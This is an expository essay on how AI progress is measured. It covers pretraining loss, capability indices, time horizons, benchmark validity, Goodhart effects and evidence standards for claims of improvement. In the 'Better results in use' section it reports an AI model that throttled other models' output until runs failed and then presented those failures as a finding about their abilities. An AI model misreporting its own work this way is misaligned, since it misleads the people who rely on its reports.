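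A more serious objection is that benchmarks and models develop together. Researchers retire tests that have become too easy and design new ones that separate the current leaders. If new benchmarks covered narrower and narrower ranges of ability, models could go from low to high scores on them quickly even as real progress slowed. The ECI's statistical model can in principle distinguish this from a real acceleration, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Those estimates assume that the curve relating ability to score has the same basic shape for every benchmark, which is convenient but hard to justify.

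Charts of the ECI and of METR's time horizons can describe the same models equally well, yet one can suggest steady progress and the other accelerating progress. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, so each fixed gain in points corresponds to multiplying the horizon by a roughly constant factor. A steady climb on the ECI is therefore an ever-steeper climb in hours. If capability were proportional to hours, each doubling of the horizon would add as much as all earlier progress combined.

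Some claims about speed can avoid the problem by comparing how long different laboratories took to cover the same range of scores. If one laboratory's best score rose from 130 to 150 in two years, and another's later did so in one, the second laboratory covered that range in half the time, however much ability the range represents. This method works for comparing laboratories or estimating how many months one is behind another. It can't show whether the best AI systems are improving faster than they used to, because the highest score reached by any system rises through each part of the scale only once.

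### Natural units

One response is to measure quantities that already have a unit, such as hours, money or error rates. If an AI system cuts the time an accountant needs for a tax return from five hours to three, the two hours saved are as long as any other two hours. An employer can therefore add up such savings across tasks and say, for example, that they have doubled since last year, without having to decide what a point on a benchmark is worth.

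A natural unit, such as hours or dollars, is an interval scale for the thing it measures, but people often want to use it to measure something else. Raising a time horizon from 1 hour to 2 adds as much human work as raising it from 9 hours to 10, but there is no reason to think the two gains take the same improvement in the model. Measuring in money is further complicated because prices respond to AI. If a model can suddenly write thousands of market reports a day, clients may pay much less for each one, and total revenue could fall even as the reports improve. Hours saved also depend on the workers' skill and how well they use the system.

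Natural units therefore work best for narrow claims. "The system makes half as many transcription errors as last year's" is clear and testable, and a hospital could calculate how much the change saves. But it doesn't measure how much more intelligent the system is. For broad claims, some critics prefer to track milestones, such as when a model first completes a certain kind of project, or to let readers compare two models' work side by side.

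### Pretraining loss

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model does this, before any later training, on text that its developer held out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in the text, the evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.25 gives 1.39, so lower is better.

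This average, also known as log-perplexity, has a natural unit because it corresponds to the space needed to store the text in compressed form. A fall of 0.1 saves about 0.14 bits per token anywhere on the scale. Loss is therefore an interval scale for predicting text, but not necessarily for the ability to do useful work, since, as Raschka points out, it measures prediction and not success at tasks.

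In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and proposed using them to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, so the predictor's quality is the key to understanding progress. Loss also has a practical advantage over most benchmarks, which stop being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly.

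Choosing which text a model must predict is still a way of choosing tasks. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase, so the results reflect only software, not medicine, law or conversation. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) criticised the common practice of reporting one figure for a mixed set of text, because the mixture contains many domains whose language differs. Its benchmark covers 546 of them. A model could improve greatly at predicting code and very little at predicting contracts, and a figure for code alone would not reveal this.

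A model will also predict the test text better if it was trained on similar text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, decided they could not fairly compare models trained on different data by loss on one fixed dataset, so they used benchmark scores. In their small-scale experiments on methods from 2019 to 2025, better data brought a 12-fold gain in computing efficiency, compared with 3.7-fold from better model designs. If OpenAI put more code like its own into its training mix in 2026, its models' loss on its own code would fall faster than their general ability to predict text improved.

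Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 90, their average losses are 0.9 and 1.0. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. That change, made in 2024, could have hidden some progress at the time but could not by itself cause a change of direction in 2026.

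### The bend in OpenAI's curve

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. They fitted two straight lines joined at the best-fitting date, February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted.

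A bend this sharp is still visible after some changes of scale. Perplexity, for example, is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. From a starting loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 lowers perplexity by 0.05, and a fall of 0.156 lowers it by 0.36. The second fall is about seven times as large as the first when measured in loss, and between six and seven times as large when measured in perplexity. It is less certain that the underlying measurements are good enough. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admitted it held out only a small amount of data.

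Measures built from task performance, by contrast, show progress speeding up. On the ECI, progress among the most capable models became roughly twice as fast around the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. Time horizons also began to grow faster at around that time. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 on, compared with an original estimate of 7 months, which raises yearly growth from about 3.3-fold to about 10-fold. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, but it could not rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for harder tasks, which could change the trend.

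Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index has a break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. More recently, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. One model above the trend could be the start of a faster trend or just an unusually good release.

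Even the acceleration of 2024 does not appear on every measure. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2 followed a single straight line. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions, which would explain why progress there didn't speed up.

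### Equal loss, unequal scores

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, showed that loss and the ECI are not two scales for the same quantity, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are. If they were, their curves could still have different shapes, but models with the same loss would have the same ECI, and both measures would rank models in the same order. In the table, the losses for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's test data and those for Claude models from Anthropic's, so losses are comparable only within a company. The capability scores are on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI and come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article.

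| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o in capability, but their pretraining losses are almost the same. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Because pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, it does not reflect the improvement that stage produces.

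GPT-4.5 is an even clearer case, because it has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score. The two metrics rank the models in opposite orders, so stretching either scale could not make them match. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most. A model that predicts well usually has at least a certain level of ability, but later training can make it much more capable.

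The same gap between the measures appears in OpenAI's history. Mowshowitz observes that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the shift to reasoning. Someone who followed only loss in that period would have seen little progress at OpenAI, while following only the ECI in 2026 would have meant missing the change in pretraining.

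METR proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December. Techkoll reports the hypothesis that models differ in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens, the extra text they write while working towards an answer. Getting better at using this extra text can raise benchmark scores while loss stays almost flat. The balance between the two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models over time. The ECI and METR's index both let models write as much as is useful, so their scores reflect both abilities, while loss measures only prediction.

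Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, with 3 points from better prediction and 12 from better use of output. If prediction later contributes 9 points a year and use of output contributes 6, the index still rises by 15, so the trend looks steady. This explanation requires either that progress in using output slowed as prediction sped up, or that prediction contributes so little to the index that even a large change is hard to see. Evaluators could test it by scoring old and new models with the same strict limit on output length. If the explanation is right, scores should then follow loss more closely. METR presents it as a possible explanation in a note, a format it reviews less than its research reports.

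### A delay followed by a catch-up

The bend in OpenAI's loss may also overstate how fast pretraining can keep improving. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The timing supports this, since the bend coincides with a model, code-named Spud, that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as the result of two years of research. OpenAI could then use computing power it had acquired during those years to train several larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be certain but considers this the leading explanation.

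On this account, neither the flat line before 2026 nor the steep line after it shows the underlying rate. Loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. That is an average fall of 0.057 a year, a little over a third of the rate since February. A catch-up should end when OpenAI runs out of delayed improvements, whereas a lasting change in research methods should keep the curve steep.

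Anthropic's loss figures provide a partial check. METR finds that they also seem to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly, and suggests this may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or about 0.020 a year. By November an internal model had reached 0.225, a fall of 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. That comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the November model is unreleased, while most of the earlier dates are release dates, which come some time after a company has finished a model.

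### Did each laboratory speed up once?

Anthropic's capability scores also suggest that its progress has doubled in speed. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at the company, and compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the later progress was roughly twice as fast, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other laboratories' models.

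The range matters because Anthropic uses this number in a policy threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that one of the threshold's conditions is overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. "Twice as fast" has a definite meaning only on an interval scale. If each point above 160 on Anthropic's index represented half as much ability as each point below it, a model line that began gaining points twice as fast after crossing 160 would not have sped up. Outsiders also have little chance to check the estimate. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

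The points on METR's chart can be read in more than one way. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the chart without its trend lines, then with only public models, then with only the largest model of each period. One version fits a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration fits the points quite well. Under that reading, the current pace is less than twice the old one, although the latest models are just as capable as under any other reading.

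A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* questions whether progress has accelerated twice across the field. It looks at each laboratory's ECI scores separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's stayed the same and then roughly doubled in late 2025. Each laboratory held the lead after its speed-up, so a chart of the best model at each date follows OpenAI first and Anthropic later.

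Two doublings in such a chart don't necessarily mean that progress is now four times as fast as before 2024, because they may come from different laboratories. Suppose OpenAI went from 8 to 16 points a year, and Anthropic later went from 10 to 20. When Anthropic took the lead, the pace at the front would rise only from 16 to 20, a gain of a quarter. This may partly explain why METR's estimate is lower when other laboratories' models are included.

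nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which simply reached Anthropic later. METR's tentative estimate, as Lorica reports it, is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Capability scores can't settle the disagreement, because both causes would raise them. Loss could help, since reinforcement learning barely affects it. If Anthropic's pretraining really did speed up in 2026, the late arrival of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, but the evidence for that speed-up is still a handful of points on one company's private data.

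## When does a gain on a metric show a general improvement?

A higher score shows that a system did better on one test, with that test's tasks, weights and working conditions. The claim that it has improved in general also covers work that nobody tested. An evaluator has good reason to make that claim if five conditions hold:

- The new system stays ahead under every reasonable set of weights.
- The tested tasks represent the tasks in the claim.
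- The developer did not train the system towards the test.
- The system succeeds consistently.
- People get better results when they use it.

### Staying ahead under different weights

People who can't agree on exact weights can often agree on limits. An employer may be unsure whether coding deserves 30% or 50% of the weight but certain that it deserves at least 20%. Reasonable measures of income inequality can disagree in a similar way, so the economist Amartya Sen suggested ranking two income distributions only when all the reasonable measures agree. The result is called an intersection ordering, and it leaves all other pairs unranked.

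In this invented example, the evaluators agree that each of three tasks should get at least 20% of the weight, so no task can get more than 60%.

| System | Coding | Medical advice | Translation | Equal weights | 60% on coding | 60% on medical advice | 60% on translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| F | 60 | 65 | 82 | 69.0 | 65.4 | 67.4 | 74.2 |
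| G | 70 | 72 | 50 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 58.4 |
| H | 55 | 68 | 58 | 60.3 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 59.4 |

The last three columns are enough to check every permitted set of weights. A weighted sum changes at a constant rate as weight moves from one task to another, so a system that scores higher than another at all three extremes also scores higher everywhere between them. E scores higher than G and H at all three extremes, and F scores higher than H. The other three pairs change order, so they stay unranked, although a plain average would rank all four systems.

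Using dominance, which allows any non-negative weights, the evaluators could rank only one pair, E above H. If they raised the minimum weight to 30%, they could rank every pair except E and F. The number of unranked pairs therefore depends on how wide a range of weights the evaluators consider reasonable, and choosing that range is another value judgement.

Stochastic dominance is a way to compare systems when people disagree about how much better one grade of work is than another. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) gives the standard definition, under which one system dominates another if its expected score is at least as high on every scale that keeps the grades in the same order. To check this, an evaluator compares the share of each system's answers that are at or above each grade.

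| Model | Acceptable or better | Good or better | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| U | 80% | 55% | 15% |
| V | 95% | 50% | 10% |

Let an acceptable answer be worth *a*, a good one *b*, an excellent one *c*, and anything worse nothing. The expected value of an answer from T is

0.90*a* + 0.60(*b* − *a*) + 0.20(*c* − *b*)

U has the same formula with 0.80, 0.55 and 0.15. T therefore comes out ahead of U whatever the three values are, as long as a better grade is never worth less than a worse one. But how either system ranks against V depends on those values. V is the better choice for someone who only needs acceptable answers, and T is better for someone who only has a use for excellent ones.

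This comparison needs only an ordinal scale, but it depends on which questions are in the test, because a different mix would change the percentages. It can also miss links between metrics. Suppose two models each give correct answers 80% of the time and polite answers 80% of the time. If the first model's wrong answers are also its rude ones, 80% of its answers are both correct and polite. If none of the second model's wrong answers are rude, only 60% of its answers are both. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that accounts for these links. It checks for "almost" dominance, which tolerates small violations and so ranks more pairs of models.

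*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) fills in the missing ranks by testing every pair of models for stochastic dominance and then merging the results with a Borda count. This gives a complete ranking, but by Arrow's theorem, adding a weak model can again change the order of two strong ones.

Whether one leading AI model scores higher overall than another often depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. The table compares two models from autumn 2026 using figures from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

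| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, all benchmarks | 166 | 164 |
| ECI, mathematics | 170 | under 170 |
| ECI, software engineering | 164 | 167 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 66 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67 | 70 |

Astra is ahead for people who care mainly about mathematics, and Fable is ahead for those who care mainly about software. Their successors are no easier to rank. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 first overall, but GPT-6.2 Astra beats it by 1318 to 1271 at building interactive 3D scenes and by 79 to 75 at robotics. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first but call it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and trading. They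 left out industries such as government and real estate because they expect the most advanced models to matter most in a few fields.

A comparison between either of these models and one from 2023 would probably pass, because AI abilities have mostly risen together.

### Whether the tasks represent the claim

A reasoning benchmark supports a claim about reasoning only if success on it depends on reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how well the benchmarks' designers had established construct validity. They found an agreed definition of the thing measured in fewer than half of the benchmarks. They warn that a high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

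The review also found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety. Suppose one model scores 70% on a test of 100 questions and another scores 74%. If their results are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and the same gap is fairly good evidence of a real difference. The standard error is smaller if both models tend to fail on the same questions, but an evaluator has to calculate it to know how much smaller.

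More test questions help only if they cover the tasks the model will be used for. Ten thousand exam questions would measure a model's exam performance very precisely, but a hospital still wouldn't know how the model handles patients who describe their symptoms badly. Old tests can also stop distinguishing between good models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were close together. On such a test, a small gain may come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

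*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with horizons from work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, Naam's method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

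The comparison is rough because Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements, and because some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone, which would shorten the internal horizons. But even if the conversion made the benchmark horizons five times too long, they would still be more than six times as long as OpenAI's.

Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. If that holds up, benchmarks exaggerate the speed of improvement as well as the current level. This would be a larger problem than a constant gap between tests and real work, which would not undermine claims of improvement because both could still rise at the same rate.

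### Training towards the test

Goodhart's law, which comes from economic policy, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Ulurmak and Kurban use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: a score combines ability with luck, so anyone who picks the highest score also picks good luck.
- Extremal: a link that holds in the ordinary range breaks at the extremes. Longer answers may be better on average until a developer rewards length so heavily that they become padded.
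- Causal: the score and the ability rise together for some other reason, so raising the score directly leaves the ability unchanged. Larger models may know more and also handle multiple-choice questions better, but practice in choosing between options won't teach a small model history.
- Adversarial: someone with an interest in the score exploits the rule, for example by entering extra models to change the order on a win-rate leaderboard.

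The regressional effect can occur even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 versions of a model on the same 100 questions, and every version has a true accuracy of 70%. If chance affects each version's score independently, the best score will be about 78% on average. The laboratory would see a gain of 8 points, but nearly all of it would disappear on a new set of questions.

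*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts taken by AI agents, describes this as one of three routes by which test information reaches a model. The other two go through the training data. Examples from the same source may end up in both the training set and the test, or the training set may contain near-copies of test questions. Developers usually search for exact matches, which can miss paraphrased questions and training sets that someone else derived from the benchmark.

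A developer can also train a model for the type of task in a test without using any of the test questions. This is legitimate, and the model does get better at that type of task, but it may not improve at anything else. One check is to give the old and new models the same practice before testing them. Suppose the old model scores 50% and the new one 65%, but after both have trained on the same thousand practice problems, they score 68% and 69%. This suggests that most of the original gap came from familiarity with the task. If they score 68% and 83% instead, the gap has some other cause.

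Small tests are especially vulnerable to targeted training, because a few tasks can change the score substantially. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about an early version of METR's time horizons, points out that the suite had only six samples in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could have used public descriptions of the tasks to decide what to train for, and success on three of the six would have raised a model's result in that range from 0% to 50%. The post doesn't show that any developer did this, and METR has since enlarged its suite.

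Training a model towards a test matters less when the score is used to support a narrow claim. A buyer who wants a model for exactly the tested task has no reason to object to this training, provided that the model also works on new examples. The training is a problem when someone takes the same score as evidence of how well the model does other kinds of work.

### Consistent success

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right, which doesn't show whether it would be right again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested this with questions that are easy for people. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote new questions and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then developed the exam in groups of four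 closely related questions, 544 questions in all.

| Result for the five best of 18 models | Score |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Consistently right across repeated tries and related questions, average | 85.8% |
| Consistently right, lowest and highest of the five | 80.5% and 92.4% |

All five models succeeded at least once in every group, so they rarely lacked the necessary ability. Across the 18 models, the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding consistently differed by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

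These figures show that a model with a very high score on single tries can still be quite inconsistent. They don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that had already caused failures.

The pattern of errors matters as well as the number. Suppose two models each average 95% on a set of 100 questions, but one always fails the same five and the other makes its mistakes at random. If evaluators ask every question four times, the model with fixed errors answers 95 questions correctly all four times, and the model with random errors does so on about 81. Users can learn to avoid the fixed errors. Random errors are harder to foresee but easier to repair, because on questions with short answers, taking the majority of three attempts would cut the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%.

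A result should also hold when the test conditions change. EconoTimes (2026) reports that changing the harness, the software that connects a model to a test, raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. The lower score used the benchmark operator's standard harness, and the higher one used a "Provider Adapter". Anyone who compared one model's score under the standard harness with another's under the adapter could mistake a change of software for a large gain in ability. The higher score may still be the relevant one for a customer who will use the same adapter.

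### Better results in use

Epoch AI has tried to replace its staff with AI models on regular tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, from October. Evaluators judged each piece of work by the standard Epoch AI applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that the company could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

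The models scored 65%, but a manager would have rejected or sent back their work on every task, so the score didn't mean that they could do 65% of the work. They may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

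*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the ECI but were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work.

| Developer's model, October and November | ECI | Average on Epoch AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | 166, then about 174 | 65%, then 65% |
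| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1, then Claude Fable 5.2 | 164, then 174 | 65%, then 82% |

If the two rounds are comparable, both companies' models gained about 8 to 10 points on the ECI, but only Anthropic's got better at Epoch AI's work. The evidence is limited because it comes from a few tasks at one research organisation. Epoch AI also drops tasks once models can do them. It removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart. Keeping the task would have raised the scores.

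Models showed weaknesses in judgement in both rounds. Hong reports that they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. METR likewise found that none of the evaluations models designed was useful to its staff. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's move towards creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

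Results from freelance work show a clearer gain. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a paying client would accept an AI agent's work on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the work with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to this standard when the index was released. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The later tests also used better supporting software, so the rise since the release isn't entirely due to the models.

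A randomised trial can separate the effect of a model from that of the people who choose to use it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is direct evidence that the newer model helped people more, but only on one task, where success is easy to measure by timing the program.

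Speeding up one step of a job may raise the final output by much less. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match. Releases may have risen less than coding activity because coding is only part of the work. If a team spends 36% of its time on coding and becomes 2.8 times as fast at that step alone, a release that took 100 days takes 64 + 36/2.8, or about 77 days, so the team can release 30% more software.

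A model may have improved even if its effect on economic outcomes is weak, because those outcomes may not change much until people speed up testing, approval or sales. But the weak effect does mean that the benchmark gain can't be used as an estimate of the economic gain.

### Publishing profiles and separate answers

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues criticized aggregate scores and proposed publishing results in enough detail for readers to check these conditions themselves. Suppose a model goes from 60 to 64 correct answers out of 100. It may have kept all 60 and added four, or it may have gained 24 and lost 20. Both give the same total, so readers need the individual answers to tell them apart. In the second case, a user will find that 20 things that used to work no longer do.

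*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should by default publish the questions, the test conditions, and each answer with its score. In its example, models released after June 2024 generally scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, than earlier models did on MMLU itself. The total scores can't show whether the newer models were more capable or had seen similar questions in training. To show that publication is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers by 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

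Publishing the questions makes it harder to keep them out of training data. Evaluators could release results for old questions and keep new ones private, though readers would have to trust the evaluators about the newest results. According to the paper, the risk of contamination is manageable and smaller than the harm from relying on benchmarks that nobody can check.

A capability profile summarises a model's thousands of answers in more detail than a single score does. To build such profiles, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or understanding of other people's beliefs. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has no upper limit. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. The researchers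 then used 15 language models' answers to work out how high a demand each model could meet on each scale.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with four abilities. If a model's levels are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. This shortfall wouldn't show up in an average, because the model's levels add up to 9 and the question's demands to only 5. A high level on one ability doesn't make up for a low level on another.

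The ratings also show that many benchmarks include demands their designers didn't intend, or have too few questions at some levels of the ability they are meant to measure. Combining ten simple sums into one exercise, where a single slip counts as failure, makes a question harder without requiring more ability. Offering a choice of answers can make a question easier. Zhou and colleagues rate these features separately to avoid mistaking them for reasoning in a profile.

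They used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The predictions were better than those of two methods that work directly from the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks new to the predictor. A claim about untested tasks needs this kind of evidence, because it tests the profile's forecasts in cases where they could be wrong.

But the new tasks were benchmark questions, so the study doesn't show that profiles predict how well a model will do in an office. It also doesn't show how much a profile adds to a single score for ranking models. In Zhu's study of economic benchmarks, three factors predicted hidden scores only slightly better than a plain average did. Profiles are likely to help most when a task makes unusual demands, or when two models have similar totals but different strengths. Readers also have to decide how much weight to give each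 part of a profile.

### What each claim needs

Claims of improvement range from narrow ones that a single experiment can support to broad ones that few published results could justify. Each claim in this list needs more evidence than the one before it.

1. "Better on this test" needs results for both systems on the same questions and under the same conditions, with a gap too large for chance to explain.
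2. "Better at this kind of task" also needs new questions that represent the task as people meet it, and a check that the gain isn't just familiarity with the test's format.
3. "More dependable at this task" needs repeated attempts and reworded questions. The evaluator should report how often the system succeeds every time, and what kinds of mistake remain.
4. "More useful to people who do this work" needs a comparison of what they achieve with each system, preferably after random assignment. METR's pilot meets this standard for one programming task.
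5. "Better overall for these users" needs evidence on all the main tasks they do, and a lead under every set of weights they consider reasonable. If some of those weights put the old system ahead, the evaluator can still say which users should prefer the new one.
6. "Better in general" needs a stated range of tasks and users, and a lead across that range under every reasonable set of weights. It also needs successful predictions about tasks that the evaluators chose after the developer had finished the system. If the system has got worse at something important within the range, the claim has to name that exception.

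## How should one decide when it is unknown which tasks will matter?

A task's weight depends partly on how likely the task is to come up, so weighting tasks for future years requires a forecast. A company choosing translation software for next month can base its forecast on last month's requests. A government deciding how fast AI development should go has no similar record from which to forecast the next decade, and it may have to act before anyone knows what people will use AI for.

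### Risk, ambiguity, deep uncertainty and unawareness

A roulette player faces risk, where people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Under ambiguity, they know the possible outcomes but not all the probabilities. In a 1961 example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is one third, but the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds.

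Deep uncertainty is broader and covers cases where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the model of the world or the values at stake. Unawareness means that some possibilities, such as a green ball in the urn, have not occurred to anyone.

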